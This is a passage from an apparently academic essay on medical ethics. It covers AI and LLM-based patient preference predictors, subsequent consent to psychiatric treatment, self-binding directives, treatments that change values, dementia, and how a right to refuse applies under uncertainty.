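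Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working patient preference predictor that uses machine learning, with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and aging. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added details about individual preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) better than the person's partner did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can help when there is nobody to ask, but the best model was only slightly more accurate than surrogates usually are (68%), and a doctor using it would still be wrong about nearly three patients in ten.

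Many critics object that group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence. A survey might find that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. A doctor who let such a man die on that basis would not have considered anything the man himself valued. One reply is that statistics are only evidence, and that a relative who says "people of his generation don't want that" is relying on them too. This seems right if the alternative is a worse guess. But the errors would not be random, because a model that learns what most people want will usually fail patients with unusual commitments, such as the Witness. For these patients, the choice they would have agreed to differs from the one with the greatest expected benefit.

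Health records may also misrepresent whole groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model might treat a patient's distrust of hospitals as a wish for more treatment. Records also tend to be less complete about what marginalized patients want.

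### Programs trained on one person

Brian Earp and his colleagues proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to meet the objection about group statistics. It would be a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, further trained on one person's emails, health records, questionnaires or interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, that they have not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

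Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people. The simulations reproduced the participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. They suggest that 85% accuracy about medical wishes would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation that scored 85% on this measure would match only 68% of their answers, which is the accuracy surrogates achieve.

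Tests on medical choices have been small so far. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict which of two cancer treatments a patient would choose. The 50 patients were synthetic, with answers generated from a model of real patients' choices. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time when every patient had the same training and test questions. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up study on kidney transplants, says in its introduction that it remains unclear whether such programs can predict differing individual preferences or only the average.

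In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had fifteen participants in Singapore tell a system based on GPT-4o about their values and how they would trade off pain and cost against a longer life. The participants then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness. In each one, they chose whether to have CPR, then saw the system's recommendation and reasons, and said whether the recommendation matched what they would want. They said it did in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

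In nine of those 65 cases, however, the participant had originally chosen the opposite, so the program's recommendation matched the first choice in only 56 cases, or about 75% of the total. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that the program seems to have influenced people. That may be harmless or even useful while someone is thinking over her own wishes, but it makes agreement a poor measure of how well the program predicts them. One participant remarked that the program "just followed what I want". The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, still gives the 86.7% figure in describing plans for a version to help older people who live alone.

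Georg Starke and Ralf Jox object that a language model may fall back on the most common views in its original training data, whatever the patient thought. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a study of programs that simulate individuals, cites earlier findings that language models struggle to reproduce human opinions and give answers that vary less than people's do. Earp and colleagues reply that engineers can adjust how strongly the personal data shape the answers, and that only tests will show how well this works. Those tests would have to include enough people with minority views, since a program could score well overall while being wrong about most of the Witnesses.

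*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's emails contain good evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them, and if they contain none, the program will produce a plausible answer without evidence. Earp and colleagues give an example that partly answers this. A program might find that in June 1990 a patient wrote to a friend that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as the friend's father did after a stroke. No family could search thirty years of messages overnight, but they could check the one that the program found. The program is therefore valuable mainly for finding evidence, and doctors have reason to distrust any prediction that comes without it.

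In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. But many wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional and leave people responsible for the decision, but a family that has seen a confident prediction may still feel obliged to follow it.

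A deeper difficulty is deciding what the program should predict. Schwan asked whether it should be the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the latter, and say that doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs merely because a patient's terror of needles would have made her refuse. Their view agrees with Enoch's. But the existing tests score programs by whether they match what people say they would choose, so a program that correctly discounted someone's fear would score worse. Nobody has an independent record of people's deep commitments to test it against. The designers would have to decide which desires count as deep, and they could easily dismiss a refusal they dislike as mere fear.

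Earp and colleagues mention a use that avoids much of this trouble. The program could draft a person's instructions while she still has capacity, and she could read and correct them. Her doctors would then be relying on something she had agreed to, though she would have agreed before she knew what the illness was like.

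## Consent given earlier or later, and treatment that changes what a person wants

The woman entering mania refuses treatment tonight. When she was well last spring, she may have asked her doctors to ignore a refusal like this one, and next month she may thank them for doing so. Hypothetical consent is only a prediction, but these would be things she actually said. Some philosophers think that her earlier request, her later thanks, or both could justify treating her. The argument is much harder to make when the treatment changes her values, because the treatment may then be the only reason she approves of it.

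### Approval afterwards

Subsequent consent is a person's approval, given afterwards, of what someone did to her. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see that they were right. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) bases a general theory of justified paternalism on the person's actual consent. According to Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Carter's conditions allow the person to agree either before or after the interference. Carter also counts it as enough if the person would agree afterwards once somebody asked her or told her a relevant fact.

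The idea fits Mill's unsafe bridge well. The officer who pulls the man back can expect him to approve as soon as he sees the broken planks, so the officer does not have to rely on his own opinion of what is good for the man.

Critics object that nobody can consent to something that has already happened. If a patient had a right in May that her doctor not inject her, it is hard to see how anything she says in June could remove it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation, and that people can do this as easily afterwards as beforehand. When a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission only later, Chwang told the student he didn't mind, though he had no particular wish to be cited.

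Being glad about the result of a treatment is different from consenting to it later. Suppose a prankster throws a woman's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. When she finds out, she may be delighted with the result and still demand that he pay for the bag. In the same way, a patient may be glad to be well and still want to sue the hospital for treating them without consent.

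A patient may also die before she can approve of her treatment, and it seems odd that a lightning strike in June could make what her doctor did in May wrong. Chwang points out that accidents can also affect reliance on earlier consent. If someone has tampered with the evidence of her decision, a surgeon may operate in good faith on a woman who refused. Both kinds of consent are open to bad luck if we judge people by the facts, but not if we judge them by what they reasonably believed. Most people judge Jill and her three drugs in the second way. On that view, a doctor needs only good grounds to expect that his patient will approve.

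The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives later judgment a more modest role in Mill's example of an officer who stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge. If the man condemns the officer afterwards, his objection makes it wrong to stop him again but doesn't make the first interference wrong, provided that nobody knew he would object. On this view, the officer's justification never depended on the man's later approval.

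The theory is less convincing when the person has refused. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, imagines a man who agrees to have his broken nose repaired but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. His surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does cosmetic work anyway, and the man loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon seriously wronged him. She adds a case in which the man is angry at first but stops minding after a few years. Chwang would have to say that the surgeon did nothing wrong, and Sun finds this implausible.

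Critics also ask about a man who has good reason to believe that women who refuse sex with him will not mind afterwards. Chwang suspects that people who imagine this case confuse not minding with being grateful, but he grants for the sake of argument that the man must not go ahead. His explanation is a special rule that, for something as intimate as sex, a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent given at any other time. The same rule protects a woman who agreed yesterday and refuses tonight, and nobody concludes from her case that earlier consent is worthless.

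Chwang's reply preserves subsequent consent in general but makes it harder to use in psychiatry. A treatment that changes how a person thinks and feels is plausibly intimate in the same way, so a refusal at the time should outweigh later approval there too. Subsequent consent would then be most useful for acts that the person had no chance to refuse, such as first aid or being grabbed by the officer at the bridge.

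### Approval that the treatment produces

Suppose a scientist seizes people in the street and alters their brains so that they approve of whatever he has done to them. If later approval were enough, he would be justified every time. Carter considered brainwashing and did not count approval that the interference itself had produced. Some such restriction is clearly needed, but it is hard to say how far it should go. If the woman recovers from her mania on an antipsychotic drug and is glad of it, the drug helped to cause her approval too. A rule that excluded all approval the treatment helped to cause would exclude hers.

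Chwang first suggests treating brainwashing as a case of someone changing her mind. People also waver before an operation, so anyone who believes in ordinary consent already needs a way to decide which of a person's opinions counts most, and surely her opinion before the brainwashing counts for more than her opinion after it. But the woman refused just before treatment, so to favor treating her, we would have to go back to what she thought before the mania began. Joel Feinberg's answer was to prefer the decision a person made most voluntarily. Chwang doubts that this always works. He imagines a creature that enjoys wearing a red hat all its life, has a single five-minute spell of lucidity, and during it forbids anyone ever to let it wear the hat again. He is not sure whether anyone should obey.

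Some approval doesn't involve a change of mind. Children raised in a cult had no earlier opinion about its rules, just as children raised by ordinary parents had none about their parents' rules. For these cases, Chwang looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's reasoning, whereas the man at the bridge still uses his own judgment when he decides whether to forgive the officer. Chwang leaves it to others to work out exactly which causes are legitimate.

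John Davis, another defender of subsequent consent, asks which opinion the person wants to prevail. Someone with two conflicting preferences may have a third about which of them others should follow, formed either before her abilities declined or as she recovers. If the woman recovers and tells her doctors to go by what she thinks when she is well, then on Davis's view they respect her autonomy by doing so, even though she wanted the opposite at the time. This third preference is a better guide than gratitude because it concerns which of her judgments should govern. But a competent brainwasher would install that preference too, so Davis also needs a restriction like Carter's.

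In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew recently suggested where to draw the line. He describes Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of unfair pressure from a partner and from society. Raising the child changes how Holt sees things, so that imaginative play, which once looked dull, becomes a way of sharing something with the child. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully valid, even though the preference behind it arose from injustice. Pettigrew contrasts Holt with someone whose family punished every sign of wanting anything for herself, and who now gives away her belongings because she has learned to want only what others want. Holt had room to pay attention to what they were choosing and make up their own mind. The second person had very little such room, and involuntary hypnosis would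 leave none.

In medicine, this suggests that a patient's approval should count most when the treatment has given her a chance to find things out. A woman whose depression lifts may go back to work, see her friends and discover whether she enjoys them, so her approval depends partly on what she discovers. If a drug simply made her content to have taken it, her approval wouldn't show that it had helped. Doctors cannot easily tell which kind of approval a new drug produces, but they can check whether some patients come to disapprove. If almost everyone approves because of the treatment itself, including the people it has harmed, their approval is no evidence that it helped. The same doubt applies to Crutchfield's secret moral enhancement, because the treated people would judge the program by the values it gave them.

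### What patients say

Many psychiatrists expect patients to be grateful in the end. Shah and Basu (2010), in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, call this the "thank you" test and cite a 2006 review by Christina Katsakou and Stefan Priebe. Depending on the study, between 33% and 81% of patients looked back on their involuntary admission as justified or on their treatment as beneficial. Part of this range may come from differences in the questions patients were asked, since a patient may think that a drug helped her but that nobody had the right to lock her up.

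The largest study, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016), analyzed data on 2,030 involuntary patients recruited in ten European countries between 2003 and 2005. Three months after admission, interviewers asked them all to rate it from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of the 1,353 patients who answered, 847 (62.6%) gave a rating above the midpoint of 5. The other 506 include people who were neutral, so fewer than 37.4% thought their admission was wrong.

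Among patients whom staff had medicated by force or under strong pressure, 57.7% approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. This difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for country, sex, diagnosis and the severity of symptoms. They found no such difference for seclusion or physical restraint. Staff do not choose at random whom to medicate, so unmeasured differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Most of the patients in the forced medication group still approved of being in hospital, but the researchers did not ask whether they approved of the forced medication itself.

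A third of the original patients, 677 people, gave no interview. The true approval rate would be about 42% if none of them approved and about 75% if all of them did. Even more patients were missing from the start of the study, because only about half of those at the hospitals were eligible and only about 48% of the eligible patients agreed to take part. The people who answered were therefore roughly one in six of those the researchers might have asked. Patients who are furious about their admission seem less likely to join a psychiatric study, which would make the published rate too high.

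Patients may also say what they think the staff want to hear. When interviewed, 152 were still in hospital and had an obvious reason to seem cooperative. Even if all 152 had approved insincerely, about 58% of the other patients would still have approved. Researchers did the interviews, which should reduce this problem, but many discharged patients still rely on the same clinic for prescriptions and appointments.

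Shah and Basu mention a more favorable study, which recruited 115 patients who lacked capacity to decide about treatment. Of those who regained capacity, 83% approved of their treatment, even if doctors had overridden what they first wanted. Defenders of the capacity rule would hope for this result, but the 83% excludes patients who never regained capacity, whom treatment helped least. In another study they cite, 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said that someone had violated them as a person during their care. Since many patients also say that their admission was justified, some of them probably believe both things.

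These figures rule out the claims that nearly all patients are grateful and that hardly any are. They cannot show that approval made the treatment permissible, and they show little about whether involuntary care improves outcomes, since nobody can ask the same patients how they would have felt if left alone. If a doctor treats a refusing patient because he expects her to approve later, and knows nothing about her except the 62.6% figure, he should expect to be wrong in about 37 of every 100 such cases. His prediction would be much more reliable for a woman who had been through four manias and thanked her doctors after each one. It would be better still if she told them in advance what to do about a fifth.

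### Instructions to follow when the patient objects

Some people with bipolar disorder or psychosis arrange, while they are well, to be treated later even if they refuse. A woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she sleeps three hours a night for a week and starts emptying her savings account, her doctors should admit and medicate her, whatever she says at the time. Such a document is called a self-binding directive or a Ulysses contract, and Dutch law provides for them. The second name refers to Odysseus, or Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. In the usual telling, he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Unlike an ordinary living will, which usually guides care when a patient cannot express a wish, a self-binding directive is meant to apply when the patient is refusing treatment.

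Consent given earlier or later doesn't usually override a present refusal. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and asks a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and always regrets it, and that he will later say the friend could have gone ahead. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear.

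It is hard to explain why Alfred can withdraw the consent he gave last week. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle it, because last week's decision was also his own. A promise made last week would still bind him today, so past decisions can have authority over present ones. Dougherty thinks people can withdraw consent because that rule serves them best. If the first consent were binding, anyone who gave it foolishly would be stuck with it. People who want to commit themselves can do so in other ways, such as promising to pay a penalty if they back out.

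It is also much easier to find out what someone in front of you wants now than what she agreed to earlier. Dougherty imagines a woman who invites a man home for sex after several drinks and then changes her mind. If her first consent were binding, he could claim he had understood it as unconditional, and a court might have to accept his excuse.

Both of these reasons are weaker for a self-binding directive. The woman's directive is in writing, and she can have a psychiatrist check it while she is well, so nobody has to rely on memory of what she said. The freedom to change her mind is valuable mainly because people learn things, and she probably hasn't learned anything new tonight about whether mania is good for her. In any case, Dougherty holds that a present refusal defeats past consent only if it is "well-formed", meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind, and he gives the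 refusal of an insane Odysseus as an example of one that isn't well-formed.

A suitable state of mind is hard to define. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined "Subtle Sirens" whose song does not drive anyone mad but changes what listeners want, so that Odysseus calmly and rationally asks to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks that a crew who kept Odysseus tied up would be kidnapping him, but an audience of philosophers he asked voted 27 to 10 that the crew could do so. The woman entering mania falls between the listeners driven mad and those who hear the Subtle Sirens, since her illness has damaged her judgment of risk but she can still talk sensibly about most things.

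Sun thinks that even an ill-formed refusal withdraws consent to what others do to one's body. Her main example is Jessica, who appeared in a popular video of a canyon swing. Earlier that day, Jessica had told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she couldn't make herself jump. At the edge, she was terrified and begged him not to, but he pushed her. She was glad afterwards. Sun argues that he wronged her even though he had her consent beforehand and something like it afterwards.

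One of Sun's arguments is that Jessica could not have known enough to bind herself. A woman who tries on a dress today can know everything about it and still can't reasonably promise to wear it unaltered in a year, because she doesn't know how she will have changed. This argument is weaker when applied to a patient who has already had several manias and admissions, because she knows what the illness and the ward are like and has seen herself in both.

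Sun relies more on bodily integrity, by which she means that a person's body is where her own experience meets the rest of the world. Autonomy gives priority to what a person endorses when she is calm, but bodily integrity concerns what is happening to her now. A person too terrified to choose autonomously still experiences an assault on her body, so she keeps the power to say no. Sun thinks this also explains why it is wrong to ignore a child's resistance.

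Sun applies the argument to a case very like the woman's. A person who values her life tells her family that if she is ever close to suicide, they should get her help, even by having her committed. She has a breakdown, they commit her, and she pleads with them so desperately that the doctors lock her alone in a room. Sun thinks the family and doctors should have done this, all things considered, but that their guilt is appropriate because they acted on the patient's body without her consent. Like Thomson's starving man, they were justified but still owe an apology.

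In practice, Sun and the defenders of self-binding directives agree about a patient who may otherwise die, but they disagree when less is at stake. Suppose the woman's manias never endanger anyone but reliably lead her to lose a job and her savings, and she has written that her doctors should medicate her by force to prevent this. On Davis's view, her instruction settles which of her preferences to respect. On Sun's, she no longer consents once she objects, and the doctors need a justification strong enough to outweigh the lack of consent. The directive still helps them, because it shows that the judgment about what matters in her life is hers and not her psychiatrist's. But anyone who thinks the experience of being held down and injected matters morally in itself, whatever the person wanted beforehand, has good reason to require a stronger justification than lost savings.

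### When the treatment changes how she would score it

In the earlier examples, a patient's life had one score with treatment and another without it. Some treatments also change the values that produce the scores. Suppose a painter has suffered for years from a deep melancholy that she believes her work depends on. A treatment would make her calm, sociable and content, and she would lose interest in painting. To keep things simple, suppose that this would certainly happen. Her scores might be:

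| | Life with treatment | Life without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 20 | 40 |
| By the values treatment would give her | 85 | 30 |

The treatment would leave her 20 points worse off by her present values but 55 points better off by the values it would give her. Calculating expected value requires one number for each outcome, and here each outcome has two. Better information about the treatment's effects would not help, because in this example they are already certain.

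A utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can avoid choosing between the rows of the table. He can ask which life would contain more pleasure and ignore what she values. But he must then approve of any treatment that makes people content, however much it takes from them. People who hold most other theories have to choose between the rows.

Using her present values respects the person who is actually there to refuse. It also fits the view that others may help people reach their own goals but may not choose new ones for them. But it lets a bad state of mind determine whether that state should be treated. A severely depressed woman may care about nothing, and by her present values recovery might be no better than staying ill. Her doctors could use the values she held before the depression, but the painter had no such earlier values.

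The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test that uses the later values. It applies to nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022), the test counts a nudge as legitimate if people would be glad of it afterwards, after thinking clearly and with all the evidence. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later pointed out a problem. Suppose the government nudges a man who wants to stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but only because it changed what he wanted. The painter's treatment would pass for the same reason.

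The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason even when people choose for themselves. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She should wait, even though she will be glad afterwards if she doesn't, because she will love the child she has and wouldn't exchange it for any other.

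Pettigrew thinks that requiring approval both before and after the change still fails as a general test, though it would rule out the painter's treatment, since she refuses it now. The test could fail if, for example, a treatment scored 45 against 40 for no treatment by a patient's present values, and 20 against 10 by the values it would give her. She would prefer the treatment both before and after it. But she would then have a life worth 20 by her new values, when she could have kept her old values and had a life worth 40 by them.

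In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short statement of his own answer, a person who faces such a change is a collective of selves with different values. She should give each self some weight and choose by the average. If w is the weight on the values that treatment would give the painter, then

value with treatment = 20(1 − w) + 85w = 20 + 65w

value without treatment = 40(1 − w) + 30w = 40 − 10w

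Treatment scores higher than no treatment when w, the weight on the contented self's judgment, is more than about 27%. With equal weights, treatment scores 52.5 and no treatment scores 35. If she stays untreated, the contented self will never exist, so arguably that self should have no say about the untreated life. The untreated life then scores 40, and w has to exceed about 31% for treatment to score higher.

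Averaging is a sensible way for the painter to think about her own choice. It is much less useful to a doctor who wants to override her, because someone has to choose the weights. If he gives her future self half the weight, he has already decided how much her refusal counts. He also has to assume that the 85 and the 40 are on the same scale, but a treatment that made people easy to please would produce high scores for that reason alone.

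In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul doubts that the painter could fill in the table at all. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most, so nobody can work out beforehand what such an experience will be worth to them. Paul suggests that a person can still reasonably choose one if she wants to discover what the new life is like. Only she can have that reason, since a doctor cannot want to find out on her behalf.

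Once a doctor has treated the painter, the calm, sociable woman she has become is the one with a right to refuse, whatever we decided about treating her beforehand. It would be wrong to reverse the treatment against her will, but it doesn't follow that the doctor was right to give it to her.

### A man who had to choose his state of mind

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to deliver a current that can relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after his operation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilizing drug did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment came back, but he could no longer leave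 his bed. They could find no setting that preserved his judgment and also let him get out of bed.

The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind but unable to move about, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but reasonably mobile. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off and he was competent to decide. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

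The man was clear-headed and in bed when he chose mania, so his approval of the device was not an effect of the device. He consented in advance to a condition in which he would lack capacity. While competent, he apparently valued moving about more than thinking clearly. Neither Carter's restriction nor the brainwashing objection applies to him.

Sun's objection could still apply if he later resisted treatment or confinement on the ward. Unusually, his doctors could lower the current and ask him again, though this would leave him bedridden while he answered. Nobody can consult the painter's former self in this way once her treatment has become permanent. That is a strong reason to prefer reversible treatments of the mind to irreversible ones, particularly when the patient's approval may result from the treatment.

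Few patients face such a stark choice. Leentjens (2017) discusses what appears to be the same man and explains that the range of usable settings had narrowed as his disease progressed. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) reports on two other Parkinson's patients who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, after the operation. Both moved much better and neither complained of any side effects, so a doctor who asked only the patients would not have learned of the harm. Their families reported it, and adjusting the current ended it.

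### Values lost to dementia

Dementia changes a person's values, and she will not recover and tell her family what she thinks of their decisions. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes two people in this position. Mr. Amato once cared a great deal about privacy and proper dress, but he now wanders half-dressed around his care home and doesn't seem to mind. Ms. Bell always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family, but she now joyfully gives them away to neighbors.

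The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser holds that something can be in a person's interests only if she is still able to care about it. On that view, Mr. Amato's lost privacy no longer harms him. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person's former values should guide how others treat her once she no longer has a view of her life as a whole. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks a person keeps her authority over what is good for her as long as she still cares about things. By that much lower standard, Ms. Bell, who plainly cares about making people happy, should have her way.

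Franklin-Hall thinks that former and present values can both count. He asks whether the person could still reconsider the value she has lost. If Ms. Bell understands why the heirlooms mattered to her and still gives them away, she has changed her mind like anyone else. If she can no longer understand it, she has not rejected the old value, and it still has some effect on what is good for her, as does the pleasure she takes in giving. He limits this claim to her well-being and notes that her family may have other things to consider. His approach seems better than the all-or-nothing ones, because people with dementia usually lose some of their values long before they lose the rest.

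It does not tell families what to do when a person resists. Sun considers someone who signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment, developed dementia, and now wants the treatment. She thinks it would be wrong to let that person die, and worse still to carry out an earlier request for euthanasia on someone who now wants to live. The case for following former values is clearest when doing so burdens the present person little. Mr. Amato's children can ask the staff to help him dress and to close his door, and he will probably not mind. If he fought the staff every morning, his old sense of dignity would be a much weaker reason to continue.

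## How a right to refuse applies when the facts are uncertain

Mr. Amato's children know what their father used to want, but in an emergency a doctor may not know whether his patient has refused treatment. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man who will die without a blood transfusion. A nurse remembers a man of the same name who carried a card refusing blood, but the name is common and nobody can find the card. The doctor estimates an 8% chance that this patient has refused blood.

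The emergency exception allows the transfusion because nobody knows what the man wants. But a doctor who believes in a right to refuse still has to explain how the exception fits with that right. Predicting what the man would choose isn't enough, because he may already have refused, in which case a transfusion would violate the doctor's duty to him.

The problem is hardest for people who think the right is absolute, so that no benefit could justify treating a patient who has validly refused. Many defenders of rights are less strict when other people are in great danger, but they usually hold that a patient's own benefit, however large, never outweighs her refusal, which raises the same problem. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) uses the term lexical priority for any ranking in which no quantity of a lesser good can outweigh some higher reason. People who rank reasons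 this way must decide what to do when they are unsure whether the higher reason applies. Huemer considers three answers and finds serious faults in all of them. He builds on Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), which raised the problem for absolute moral prohibitions.

### No risk, any risk or a threshold

On the strictest view, the doctor may not take any risk of violating the right. He would have to let the man die because of a card that probably belongs to someone else. Out of a hundred such patients, he would let 92 die who had not refused treatment, to avoid wronging the eight who had. Better records would not solve the problem, because the chance of a refusal is never quite zero. Even a patient who has signed a consent form may have signed it under pressure he hid from his doctor.

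Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the Paralysis Problem. The philosopher Shelly Kagan wrote that people who followed such a rule would "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Huemer's argument suggests that even staying in the corner might not avoid the risk of breaking a duty. If there is an absolute duty to keep promises, the person may have promised to be somewhere else and forgotten.

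A right to refuse would protect nobody under the most permissive rule, which applies the right only when the doctor is certain of the refusal. A doctor is never quite certain, because even a patient who says no in person may have misheard the question, or may lack capacity in a way that the assessor missed. A large enough benefit could therefore justify overriding any refusal.

Most people would look for a threshold in between. Suppose the doctor must not treat if the chance of a refusal is above 10%, but may treat below that if the benefit is large enough. He could then give the transfusion at 8% but not at 12%. Courts do something similar when they convict defendants whose guilt is very likely but not certain.

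One objection is that the threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to see why a 9.9% chance of violating someone's right should be acceptable for a good enough reason when a 10.1% chance is unacceptable for any reason. Defenders could reply that many useful rules have arbitrary limits, such as speed limits. But a speed limit is a practical convention, while the threshold is supposed to mark where an absolute duty begins.

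### How small risks add up

Jackson and Smith's more serious objection concerns two skiers, each of whom is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The person with the rifle thinks she ought to kill a skier who means to kill, but that killing one who has no idea of the danger is absolutely wrong. She doesn't know whether either skier is innocent, so she sets a threshold, the highest chance of innocence at which she may shoot. The chance that a given skier is innocent may be just below that threshold, while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. Shooting either skier would then be permissible on its own, but shooting both would not.

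The doctor faces the same difficulty if a second unconscious man arrives, also with an 8% chance of having refused, and the two chances are independent. Under a 10% threshold, the doctor may treat either man. But the chance that he violates at least one right by treating both is

1 − (0.92 × 0.92) ≈ 15.4%,

which is above the threshold. For ten such patients, it is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

Two acts that are fine separately can be wrong together. In Huemer's example, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. Cutting one wire changes what cutting the other does. The two transfusions have no such connection, since giving blood to one man doesn't affect whether the other refused it. Huemer therefore thinks that if the doctor may treat each man whether or not he treats the other, he may treat both.

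A defender of the threshold could apply it to the combined risk of everything the doctor does, so that each risk uses up part of an allowance. After treating the first man, the doctor could treat a second only if the chance of a refusal were below about 2.2%, while a colleague who had just come on duty could treat the same patient even if the chance were 8%. If the allowance covered the whole hospital, the first few emergencies of the year might use it up. Huemer shows that a similar allowance would make criminal courts impossible. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, their combined risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it.

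The defender could instead judge every treatment separately. Jackson and Smith reply with a case in which one bullet kills both skiers. The doctor might also sign a single order releasing blood for both men. It would be strange if he were allowed to treat them by signing two orders but not by signing one.

### Counting each patient separately

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. (Enoch's account of hypothetical consent came up earlier.) As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they propose asking how likely someone is to violate each particular person's right. The first man faces an 8% risk, and having another man in the next room doesn't increase it. He can object to the risk the doctor imposes on him, but not to the combined 15.4%, which is not a risk to anyone in particular.

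On this view, the doctor may treat both men, or all ten, using as many or as few orders as he likes. The proposal fits well with Nozick's and Rawls's point about the separateness of persons. If one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss, it seems consistent to say that one patient's risk does not make another's worse.

The risks can still add up for one patient. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the man refused blood and a separate 8% chance that he refused surgery. Under a 10% threshold, the doctor may do either but not both. Huemer counts this against the proposal but admits that such cases are less common. The result is not clearly wrong, since the man has a stronger complaint when someone takes two chances with his rights. A second bag of blood would not raise the chance of wronging him, because both transfusions wrong him only if he refused blood.

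Huemer's other objection is more damaging. He imagines Joe, a soldier in a just war who can end it and save many lives in several ways. Joe can shoot the brother of the enemy's leader, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. With a threshold of 10%, Joe must not shoot the brother but may destroy a city.

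A similarly odd case can arise in a hospital. Twenty patients have clearly refused a drug, and a machine puts it into the drip of one of them at random, without anyone learning whose. Each patient's risk is 5%, so a large enough benefit could justify using the machine, even though it would certainly violate somebody's right. Forbidding acts that the doctor knows will violate someone's right would rule out the machine. But it would also stop a doctor from treating a thousand unconscious patients who each had an 8% chance of having refused, since he would be practically certain to violate some of their rights. Pooling the risks had the same result.

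Using the machine seems wrong mainly because the doctor knows that all twenty patients have refused. In the emergency room, he gives blood to people who have probably not refused it. A risk threshold for each patient cannot distinguish the two cases, since the risk is below 10% in both.

### A threshold of one half

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. Deontologists accept constraints, as defenders of rights do. Tarsney starts from a principle that is hard to reject, which is that we should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Each gives an even chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket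 gives any chance of $2, so it dominates, and nobody who wants money has a reason to choose the heads ticket.

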